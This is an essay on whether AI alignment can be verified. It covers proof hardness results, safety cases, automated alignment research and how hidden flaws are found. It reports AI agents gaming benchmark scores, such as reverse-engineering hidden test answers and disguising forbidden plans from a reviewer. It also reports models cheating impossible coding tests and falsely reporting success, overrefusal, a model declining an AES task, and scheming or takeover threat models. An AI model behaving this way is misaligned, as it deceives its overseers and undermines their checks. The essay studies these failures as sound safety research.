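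Suppose a checker could examine any program and correctly report whether it ever issues some forbidden command. For any program P and input x, we could then write a program Q that simulates P on x without carrying out P's commands, and issues the forbidden command if and only if P finishes. Checking Q would therefore show whether P finishes on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so the checker cannot exist.

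Rice's theorem still allows proofs about particular programs. For example, it is easy to prove that a program that counts down from ten and stops will finish. The theorem excludes a checker that gives a correct verdict on every program, but it allows one that sometimes answers "I can't tell", and a developer can refuse to use any program that gets this answer.

The theorem also assumes unlimited memory. Agarwal acknowledges that it therefore does not cover present language models, which have finite precision and a fixed context window (the maximum amount of text a model can take in at once). In principle, someone could run such a model on every possible input, but there are too many to check in practice. For example, a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and a context window of 100,000 tokens has about 10^500,000 possible full-length inputs.

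### What the hardness results cover

Katz and colleagues studied networks of ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Finding an input that makes such a network break even a simple rule is NP-complete. A proposed answer is quick to check, but nobody knows a method that finds answers quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Each unit is either on or off, so a network with 300 of them has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Katz and colleagues could still prove results about networks of this size because their algorithm could ignore many of the units during its search.

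Language models use a different design, the transformer, in which attention lets each position in a text draw on information from others. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) studied a simplified version in which each position attends to just one other. They showed that deciding whether such a transformer accepts any input is EXPSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable with an exponential amount of memory. For safety purposes, "accepts" can be read as "answers with a forbidden action". Under standard assumptions, solving the problem takes doubly exponential time in the worst case.

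The proof relies on a small transformer that can check whether a text counts correctly up to an enormous number. As a parameter n increases, the transformer grows only moderately, but the shortest text it accepts has at least 2^(2^n) symbols. For n = 10, that is more than 10^308 symbols, more than any user will ever type or any context window will ever hold. If a checker only has to consider texts that fit into a fixed window, the problem becomes roughly as hard as the one for ReLU networks, because anyone can test a proposed counterexample by running the model on it.

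The result doesn't directly cover the attention mechanism in commercial models, which mixes information from many positions. Bergsträßer and colleagues show that some restricted versions are easier to check, but they write that transformers remain largely beyond practical verification tools.

Yao (2025) concludes in *The Alignment Trap* that alignment through machine learning rests on a logical contradiction. One of Yao's proofs turns any logical formula into an AI policy that is safe exactly when the formula is true for all values of its variables. Checking whether a formula is always true is coNP-complete. A counterexample is quick to check, but nobody knows a quick general way to show that none exists. Checking whether a policy is safe must therefore be at least as hard.

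Yao admits that this is a worst-case result but argues that a highly capable AI will search for edge cases and so turn every deployment into a worst case. This confuses two kinds of worst case. An AI that searches for edge cases is a good reason to want a proof that covers every input, but the complexity result is about the worst policy anyone could submit to the checker, and developers can choose which policies to build. Yao also argues that safe policies have measure zero, so a random draw would almost surely miss them. But in the sample the paper offers as support, 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met its safety threshold.

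Agarwal combines earlier hardness results with a theorem about evidence to argue that no checker can be at once sound (never approving a misaligned system), complete (never rejecting an aligned one) and fast. The main example is a program with a single number θ between 0 and 1. It outputs 1 when its input is greater than θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Programs with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a checker that doesn't try any inputs in that range can't tell the programs apart.

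This is the familiar limit of behavioural testing. Agarwal's second theorem applies to checkers that can only query a system, whereas formal verification works from the code or the weights, and a checker that can read the program can look up θ. Agarwal also trained a network with 32 hidden units to keep its output above 0.5 throughout a square region. A fast verification method certified up to 49% of the region but was inconclusive for 64% or more. A slower method could probably have determined whether the output stayed above 0.5 in the rest, since Katz and colleagues had handled networks about ten times as large nine years earlier.

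### Designing systems for proof

A developer needs only one useful system with a proof, not a method that works for every possible network. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, want to build every powerful AI system this way. AI would discover useful knowledge and algorithms, people would write the specification with AI's help, and AI would then write ordinary code and a proof that the code meets the specification. Nobody would have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, because proofs are easy to check even when they are very hard to find. The checker for one proof system, Metamath, is only 300 lines of code. Secure hardware would run a powerful program only if it had a valid proof.

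Most of the deployed programs would not be neural networks, which Tegmark and Omohundro consider too messy to verify. They think networks are powerful because they learn well, and that AI tools could translate what a network has learned into ordinary code that runs just as fast. This translation is the most doubtful part of the plan. They concede that an AI may need to be at least as capable as AGI before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, which some researchers think would be too late. They propose instead that a second AI study the first one's network and extract what it has learned.

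Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that provable safety is the only path to controllable AGI. By Gödel's completeness theorem, a statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms has a proof. They infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be a way to violate it, which a hostile AI may find. But the theorem only implies that the property fails in some model of the axioms, and that model may not describe the actual machine. A proof may also exist but be too long for anyone to find. So a missing proof is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the system has a flaw.

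*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of approaches with three parts: a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or at least a reliable upper limit on the probability of harm. The AI can remain an opaque neural network if the verifier can show that its outputs meet the specification. This could avoid much of the difficulty with transformers, since checking one proposed plan may be far easier than checking everything the planner might propose.

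An obvious objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a policy that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)^n

Suppose, for illustration, that ε is one in a million. After a million steps, the guarantee has fallen to 37%.

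They also argue that sufficiently accurate models must be possible, because an AI that can carry out a complicated plot must be able to predict the world. But such an AI needs only one plan that works, whereas a safety guarantee requires a model that is right about everything the system might do. The AI's knowledge may also be stored in a network in a form nobody can audit. Their more convincing point is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes those assumptions explicit.

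Some of the assumptions behind formal proofs have already failed. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. Hardware seems the more urgent problem, but *On Controllability of AI* (2020) also quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories.

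*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026), a recent attempt to bring proofs to language models, is much more modest than these plans. It presents machine-checked guarantees for systems built around such models. One guarantee concerns how much a text's embedding (the list of numbers that represents it) changes when the text is edited. The mathematics is sound, but the guarantee depends on an inequality that holds for 98–100% of long paragraphs and only 20–30% of short adversarial queries. The guarantee therefore often doesn't apply when someone is trying to trick the system.

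### Stating the right theorem

Finding proofs has become much easier since these proposals appeared. The best AI prover that Tegmark and Omohundro could cite in 2023 had proved 82.6% of the theorems in Metamath's library, all of which people had already proved. In November 2026, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions for the proof checker Lean.

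Better provers won't help if the shortest proof about a huge network is astronomically long. But for systems designed to be provable, the main difficulty is now stating the right theorem. Nobody has an exact statement of "this AI does what its users intend", whereas mathematicians had an exact statement of VP ≠ VNP for more than forty years before anyone proved it.

The specification gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what people want. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice is harmful depends on many kinds of facts, so the specification would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to read its beliefs. People also disagree about what counts as harm. A simpler measure that normally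 tracks harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimizes for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law.

Some valuable specifications are much easier to write. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a computer that nobody can access without valid credentials, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest DNA synthesizers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Such devices would limit what a misaligned AI could do, whatever its aims. But a synthesizer that cannot make any pathogen on a list may still make a new one.

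AI could also help with specifications, for instance by looking for cases where two candidates disagree, but we would again have to ask whether we can trust it. A sound checker would reject a false proof from a misaligned AI, but the AI could propose a specification that fails to rule out some harmful behavior and then supply a valid proof that a system meets it.

### Alignment as an ongoing task

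Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that no specification can be final, and that alignment is therefore an ongoing task rather than a property to verify once. This would undermine any plan to pause AI development until someone has proved AI safe. In one of Großmann's examples, an AI helps a drug company optimize a protein interaction. A new pathogen later emerges that relies on a similar interaction, which makes the same help dangerous. A proof that the AI met its original specification would still be valid, but the specification would be out of date. People's values also change, and AI systems may influence the values people use to judge them.

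Großmann also argues that developers can't guarantee alignment across open-ended conditions even when they have a fixed target, citing the hardness results of Katz, Bergsträßer, Agarwal and Yao. Großmann concedes that these worst-case results don't rule out success in restricted settings, but maintains that the worst case is the right standard for a general guarantee. This argument has the same weakness as Yao's defence. A proof about one system must cover all of that system's inputs, but the proof method doesn't have to work on every system. Großmann's reply to Dalrymple and colleagues is stronger: their guarantees depend on the specification and the world model, and an accurate world model is a lot to assume in an open and changing environment.

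Großmann's third claim is that aligned systems can still cause harm together. In one experiment that Großmann describes, organizations of AI agents achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria. Großmann admits that none of the studies of this kind established that the individual agents were aligned. Engineers can also sometimes prove that a whole system is safe from proofs about its parts, if each part's specification says what it assumes about the others. But Großmann's claim holds for AI systems that deal with people and institutions, because engineers can't do the same for those.

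How strongly the argument applies depends on what people want to align AI with. Großmann is mostly concerned with human values in general, which change. A narrower requirement, such as an AI never resisting shutdown or copying itself to outside computers, should change much less. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a loss of control could accept nearly everything Großmann says about values and still hope for a lasting solution to that narrower problem.

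Großmann recommends continuous monitoring and repeated reassessment instead of one-time certification. This makes sense for harms that build up slowly and are reversible. It would not help against a system that seizes control soon after release, because by then nobody could act on the reassessment. Even if alignment is never finished, somebody has to decide before each release whether that system is safe enough.

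## How errors in alignment research escape notice

The person who approves a release will rarely have read all the research behind it. They rely on a safety assessment, which combines many pieces of evidence into an overall judgement of how risky the system is to deploy. Such an assessment can be badly wrong even if everyone who worked on it was competent and honest. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the British government's AI Security Institute, explains how this could happen and why it may happen more often once AI does the research.

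The plan they examine resembles Leike's. People and copies of the current AI system, Agent N, work out how to align its successor, Agent N+1. They then estimate the probability that Agent N+1 is scheming, meaning it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the risk looks low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which joins the research on Agent N+2.

This plan fails if Agent N is itself scheming and sabotages the work. It also fails if nobody finds a way to align Agent N+1, but in that case the developer knows. Bowkis and colleagues set both problems aside and consider false completion, in which a project whose agents are not scheming produces a convincing but wrong solution.

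### Work that people judge badly

Some research tasks have a clear test of success, such as proving a theorem. Others have no clear test but are still easy to check. Anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few people could write down a rule for it. A hard-to-supervise task has no clear test of success, and human judges make systematic errors on it. A developer could reduce random errors by averaging the opinions of many judges, but averaging does not remove errors that the judges share.

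Alignment research is full of such tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They measure proxies, such as honesty scores or the behaviour of small models deliberately trained to misbehave, and then have to decide what the results imply about a more capable system. Even routine work involves judgement. An agent that looks for misbehaviour has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build a scenario, and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

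Errors also escape notice in other sciences, but researchers usually correct them eventually. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a medium thought to carry light waves, and physicists abandoned the idea after Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Bowkis and colleagues note that this kind of correction works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. In alignment, deploying a misaligned system may be the test that exposes a mistake.

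In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. In some fields, they mostly check whether a number has gone up. In sciences such as biology, they also have to interpret experiments, but new data constrain their interpretations. In what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can only think and argue, and their record is much weaker. Carlsmith regards much of alignment research as ordinary experimental science and is fairly optimistic about evaluating it, but accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. So people may judge most individual experiments well and still get the risk estimate wrong, and the decision to deploy depends on that estimate.

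### Why AI may make the errors harder to find

Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, which removes the mistakes reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model makes 50 obvious errors and 50 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones. If training removes exactly the errors they catch, 5 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain. The work now has half as many errors, but reviewers with the same catch rates would find only 18% of those that remain, compared with 50% before, so they would overestimate how much the work had improved.

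AI systems may also make mistakes that no human colleague would make. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. This mistake is easy to fix once somebody sees it, but a reviewer may not think to look for it. Agents also produce more work than people can read carefully. Once agents start inventing their own measures of alignment, a flaw in one measure will affect all later research that relies on it. Eventually their arguments may use concepts that people can't follow.

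Evidence for this from current systems is mixed. On coding tasks that are impossible to complete, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples, according to figures that Bowkis and colleagues cite from the companies' own reports. These models sometimes produce work that is meant to pass rather than to be right. But the testers knew the tasks were impossible, so the cheating was easy to spot, and the figures do not measure how often a model makes mistakes that reviewers miss.

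Carlsmith adds that people normally judge work partly by what they know about its author. A detective may believe a detailed, consistent alibi because few suspects could invent one, but a superintelligent suspect could do so easily. Researchers can usually assume that a colleague is trying to get the right answer. They have less reason to assume this about an AI, so a paper should reassure them less if an AI wrote it.

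### Automated researchers with a score to raise

One way to avoid human misjudgement is to give AI only those problems where an objective score decides. Anthropic tried this twice in 2026. In April, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported an experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weak model's supervision. The weak model stands in for people who have to supervise an AI more capable than themselves. It labels examples, such as which of two chat replies is better, and gets many of them wrong. The agents' score was the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

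(strong model's result − weak model's result) / (result with correct labels − weak model's result)

Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000.

The agents' methods carried over unevenly to new settings. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports that the best method, developed on chat data, scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. Another method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, which could have been noise. They suspected that the simple way they had applied the method was to blame.

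The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and had the strong model choose it, ignoring the weak model. In the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score best. Others worked out the hidden test answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of this, and when they blocked some of the tricks, the agents found new ones. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected.

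Researchers usually guard against such tricks by testing on unfamiliar data. But in mathematics and coding, some of the shortcuts also worked on test sets that Wen and colleagues had deliberately made different from the training data. The new test sets evidently contained the same exploitable patterns. A good result on an unseen test is therefore weaker evidence if the people who built it also built the original test.

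The August experiment was broader. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten known problems, including deception, flattery of the user, and obedience to instructions hidden in documents. Five agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours, training small open models for about half an hour per attempt. On each of several benchmarks, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score a method closed. They then took the geometric mean, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve.

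The best methods closed from 26% of the gap for flattery to 96% for exploiting flaws in a goal. On all ten problems, the top method also improved scores on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. The methods nearly always did better than the original model in Petri, an automated audit of the kind Leike describes.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas of 28 safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers worked on. But each researcher had up to eight hours to write a proposal and never saw a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

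The review found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these cases, an agent reran the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. A few agents tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods the team reported came from a cheating attempt. But the reviewer was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as the researchers, so it may share their blind spots, and 2.4% is best read as a minimum. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most of the cheating, because the model still tends to reveal it in its written reasoning.

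### What an objective score leaves out

Chen and colleagues reply directly to Bowkis, arguing that their setting is comparatively safe to automate because they test fixes against an objective benchmark instead of relying on fallible human judgment. This is a good answer on whether a method improves a benchmark score, but people still have to decide which benchmarks to use and what an improvement means.

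In a follow-up experiment, Chen and colleagues found that a method that improves results on one benchmark may not help on others. When a team of agents optimized a single benchmark for hidden instructions, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. The method closed only 2% on a second benchmark and made the model worse on a third (−12%). Three more teams each optimized one benchmark for resisting harmful requests, and their best methods made almost no difference on average to results on tests they hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues recommend using as many benchmarks as possible, and say it is hard to predict how well results on any one will carry over.

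A model can also do well on tests of harmful requests by refusing nearly everything. The experimenters therefore required models to answer at least 58% of harmless requests, and some of the methods they rejected had brought that figure down to 6%. The check worked only because they had anticipated the problem.

Anthropic's summary of the August work says that Claude improved the benchmarks "without degrading capabilities", but in the full report, scores for following instructions fell on all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. Each method still passed the capability check because the sample was small and the check rejected only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but cannot certify that capability is unchanged. If the changes had been pure noise and independent of one another, all ten would have been negative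 only about once in a thousand times. They weren't fully independent, because every check used the same 200 prompts. Even so, the methods probably made the models somewhat worse at following instructions. No single result established this, so anyone who only counted the ten passes would have missed it.

The experiment closest to the plan that Bowkis describes used Claude Sonnet 5 to align an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. However, Sonnet 5 was optimizing for the same audit that produced the 65% figure. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that such audits are only proxies for misbehaviour in real use, and that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark. They also did not test whether the gains survive extensive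 further training on other tasks.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose that the evidence looks excellent and a safety assessment puts the risk of catastrophe very low. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a figure is only the risk if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then the total risk is

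P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

For illustration, assume that the risk is 0.01% if the argument is sound, that there is a 5% chance that it is unsound, and that the risk in that case is 20%. The total is

0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.05 ≈ 0.0101

or about 1%. This is a hundred times the figure in the assessment, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. If the developer reduced the 0.01% to zero by making the system safer in every way the argument considers, the total would still be 1%.

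People who disagree about AI risk will mostly disagree about the 20%, which is roughly the risk they would have assigned without the safety argument. Someone who thinks that training rarely produces dangerous aims might say 1%, which lowers the total to about 0.06%. Someone who expects misalignment by default might say 80%, which raises it to 4%. So the same assessment should reassure these two people to very different degrees, even if they agree on how likely it is to contain a mistake.

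Ord and colleagues developed the formula for low-probability disasters and applied it to particle colliders, which some people feared might create a black hole or a form of matter, called strange matter, that would consume the Earth. One analysis for a collider at Brookhaven put the risk from strange matter below 2 in a billion per year. If each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the stated limit on the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10^-40 when discussing collider safety, but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

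Doubt about an argument can raise or lower a moderate estimate of risk, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall, so doubt can only raise it. The formula still doesn't forbid everything that might conceivably end the world. Ord and colleagues argue that dropping a pencil has no plausible way of causing a catastrophe, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause one. Advanced AI is different because many researchers have described plausible ways it could cause a catastrophe.

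There are no good figures for how often safety arguments about AI are flawed. By one estimate, journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. The true rate of serious flaws must be higher, since many never lead to a retraction. Alignment is a younger field with less settled methods, so its rate is unlikely to be much lower.

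Flaws can also stay hidden for years. The Brookhaven collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom found a gap in its safety argument. The argument relied partly on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Earth, but if they had, nobody would have been left to observe it. Their corrected analysis put the risk below one in a trillion per year, so the collider was apparently safe despite the flawed argument. A simple, widely used search routine in the standard Java library contained a bug for nine years before anyone found it. The routine failed only on very large lists. Methods that work on today's AI systems could likewise fail when the systems become much larger.

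Other errors come to light only through an accident. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons. The designers were experts who knew that the stakes were high, but they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15. Fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of the crew.

### Evidence that fails together

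A second argument can make up for a flaw in the first if it doesn't share that flaw. Ord and colleagues praise a safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider for doing this. Its first argument was that any black holes would quickly decay. If that was wrong, known physics still suggested that dangerous black holes could not lose their electric charge, so cosmic rays would already have produced some that stayed trapped in the Earth. If that was wrong too, black holes able to consume the Earth quickly would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. All three arguments would have to fail before there was much to worry about.

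AI safety assessments may cite far more evidence but gain much less from it. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. Suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being flawed, and one sound paper is enough to support the assessment. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten are flawed is 0.2^10, or about 1 in 10 million. With the other numbers from the earlier example, the total risk is then close to the official 0.01%.

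Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, which has a 5% chance of being wrong. Each paper may still have a 20% chance of being flawed overall, so a reviewer who reads only one will find it as convincing as before. But there is now at least a 5% chance that all ten fail together, which brings the total risk back to about 1%. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would barely reduce that risk.

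AI research is likely to have many such connections. Copies of the same model share their training and their weaknesses, and the people who review their work share biases too. Some connections are obvious, as when two papers use the same interpretability method. Others may exist only across a larger group of papers, no two of which are correlated. Connections can also appear suddenly. If Agent N+1 learns to manipulate its own training, every result that assumed it couldn't will fail at the same time.

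A developer could ask an agent to pick out a few decisive papers, so that people have fewer connections to understand, but the assessment would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest mapping the connections between pieces of evidence in a network of probabilities, as engineers who write safety cases do. This should help with the connections people know about, but the network will leave out any shared assumption that nobody has noticed.

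### Training AI to judge better

Human approval is an unreliable guide on tasks that are hard to supervise, so Bowkis and colleagues consider two other ways to train AI for them. One is generalisation, which means training the AI on an easier task and hoping the skill carries over. For example, an AI might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest. The two tasks look similar, but an AI trained on the existing tests can only learn what those tests measure. If they measure honesty poorly, the AI may become very good at predicting the wrong thing. Developers also can't check directly whether the skill has carried over, because they can't reliably judge the harder task. To find out, they would need either a much better theory of generalisation or a better way to judge the work.

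Scalable oversight aims to use AI to help people evaluate work they couldn't evaluate alone. Typically, a protocol breaks a hard question into easier ones, or has two AIs debate it until the judge only has to settle one small point. Some of the smaller questions will still call for judgement, such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another. That may be tolerable as long as each question is easier than the original. Combining the answers is a more serious problem. In a debate about a logical argument, one false step is enough to reject it, but a safety assessment combines many probabilities that depend on one another, and Bowkis and colleagues know of no existing protocol that handles this well.

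Carlsmith shares some of these doubts. A large team of untrained online workers probably couldn't evaluate new research in string theory, even if the task were split into small parts and AIs debated each one. But Carlsmith's immediate goal is AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts, and people should find its work much easier to evaluate than a superintelligence's. Companies will also have strong reasons to solve the problem, since they want AI to do many other jobs whose results are hard to judge.

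Carlsmith would automate experimental research first. Large numbers of automated researchers could then test oversight methods, study how AI systems generalise, and improve interpretability, which would help people evaluate the more conceptual work. Anthropic's results make automating experiments look realistic, at least for problems with good benchmarks. They are less encouraging about using those experiments to help evaluate conceptual work, because even on problems with good benchmarks the agents' methods sometimes failed in a new setting for reasons the researchers could only guess at.

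Bowkis and colleagues propose testing oversight protocols on questions that only experts can answer, or on finished research the AI has not seen. Experimenters could then measure how often a protocol leads non-experts to the right answer. To rely on that protocol for a system more capable than every expert, they would have to assume that the protocol helps experts judge the system as well as it helped non-experts judge the experts' work.

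## What further work is worth once alignment appears solved

A developer may eventually have alignment methods that pass every test it can run and a safety assessment that its reviewers believe. In a deadline model, further research has no value after that point. A simple model that allows for hidden flaws can be used to estimate roughly how much that research could be worth.

### A model of hidden flaws

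Let p be the probability that the apparent solution has a serious flaw. Let λ be the monthly rate at which checking finds the flaw if there is one, so that an existing flaw escapes notice for t months with probability e^(−λt). By Bayes' rule, after t months without a find the probability of a flaw is

p e^(−λt) / (p e^(−λt) + 1 − p)

If we assume, for illustration, that p = 30% and λ = 0.1, checkers need ten months on average to find an existing flaw. The probability of a flaw falls to 19% after six months of checking that find nothing, and to 11% after twelve. The first month of checking has about a 2.9% chance of finding a flaw, which is a lot for one month's work if the flaw would have caused a catastrophe.

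This assumes that checkers could eventually find any flaw. Existing checks may never expose some of them, such as a flaw that shows only when an AI has a real chance to take over. Suppose current methods can find only 60% of the flaws a solution might have. However long the same checks run without a find, the probability of a flaw never drops below

(0.3 × 0.4) / (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

| Clean months so far | Probability of a flaw if checks can find all flaws | Chance that the next month finds one | Probability of a flaw if checks can find 60% | Chance that the next month finds one |
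|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 2.9% | 30% | 1.7% |
| 6 | 19% | 1.8% | 24% | 1.0% |
| 12 | 11% | 1.1% | 20% | 0.6% |
| 24 | 4% | 0.4% | 16% | 0.2% |

A clean record looks the same whether or not a developer's checks can find every flaw. After two years without finding a flaw, a developer who wrongly believes that its checks can find them all will put the probability of a flaw at 4% when it should be 16%.

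Once alignment appears solved, a new kind of check is worth much more than repeating the old ones. Suppose a new method can find half of the flaws that the old checks miss, at the same monthly rate. Its first month has about a 0.7% chance of finding a flaw, compared with 0.2% for another month of the old checks. If the new method also finds nothing for long enough, the probability of a flaw can fall to about 8%.

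As in ordinary software, the easy flaws tend to turn up first. If each findable flaw has its own discovery rate, drawn from an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1, it takes two years without finding a flaw, instead of one year, to bring the probability of a flaw down to 11%.

### How discovery slows down in software and cryptography

There are no finished alignment solutions from which to estimate p and λ. But programmers and cryptographers have spent decades checking work that seemed finished.

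Fuzzing is a good example of repeating the same checks. It involves feeding a program huge numbers of randomly generated inputs and watching for crashes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, analysed tests of almost three hundred programs and found that doubling the computing power halves the time needed to find the same bugs, but each additional bug within a fixed time takes exponentially more computing power. They imagine a company that has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month, and finds five. An attacker who then wanted to find five more in a month would need at least 250 million machines.

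Long-run studies of single programs mostly find a decline too. Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* followed OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for seven and a half years and found strong statistical evidence that reports of old flaws were becoming less frequent. Shi, Zou and colleagues' *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?* extended the data to 22 years, added nine years of the Firefox browser, and found that both programs had become more secure. However, the data in Rescorla's *Is finding security holes a good idea?* could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

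Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a new kind of checker, Anthropic's AI model, had found a bug that let attackers crash OpenBSD machines remotely. The faulty code dated from 1998, the year the data in both OpenBSD studies begin. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video library that engineers had fuzzed extensively. That flaw appears only when a single frame contains 65,536 slices, but ordinary video has a handful and random inputs would almost never have so many. According to Techzine, Mozilla used the new model to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 148.

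Discovery can slow down because few flaws remain or because the current methods have found most of what they can, and the number of reports can't be used to tell which. *STADS* (2018) proposes measuring the remaining risk after a fuzzing run that finds no flaws by estimating the probability that the next input triggers any new behaviour. That probability is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a new flaw, and in one run it was about 2 in 100 million after 100 hours. But the estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (2023) argues that 300 hours of fuzzing without a find provide little or no evidence about the flaws that remain. Ecologists can estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching two samples and counting the fish that appear in both, but this method needs independent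 samples, which fuzzing doesn't produce.

We can roughly estimate p from cryptography. In 2017 the American standards agency NIST published 69 proposed schemes for protecting data against quantum computers. Bernstein (2023), in *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, counted a scheme as broken if its smallest version was easier to attack than a benchmark NIST had set. Researchers broke 21 schemes in the first round of public attack, which lasted about 13 months, and 12 of the other 48 in the nearly five years that followed. If they searched equally hard throughout, which is doubtful, the simple model fits these numbers with p at about 48% and λ at about 0.08 a month. For schemes that survived the first round, p was at least 25%.

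NIST's selection did not lower the figure. NIST chose 28 of the original schemes for its second round, and researchers later broke 10 of them, or 36%. Bernstein suggests that NIST may have favoured speed over security, or that the schemes it chose attracted more attackers. Some of the difference may also be luck, since a single advance broke four of them. One scheme, SIKE, reached the fourth round a few weeks before researchers broke it with an attack that took ten minutes on one processor core.

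HAWK, a signature scheme in a later NIST competition, had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find a symmetry that cut the expected work of attacking a small version from 2^64 to 2^38. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) proves that an attacker only needs to solve lattice problems of about half the original size. A security proof shows that breaking a scheme is at least as hard as solving a certain puzzle, but it can't rule out this kind of surprise because, as *Summary of the HAWK attack* points out, the puzzle itself may be easier than it looks.

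The rate of discovery also depends on whether anyone expects to find something. One of the AI agents working on HAWK dismissed the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. When Anthropic turned to AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, Claude at first wouldn't try, reasoning that AES was too well studied for anything easy to be left. After more prompting, it found a much faster attack on a weakened version. People who believe that alignment is solved may search with less conviction, which would lower λ just when they are relying on it.

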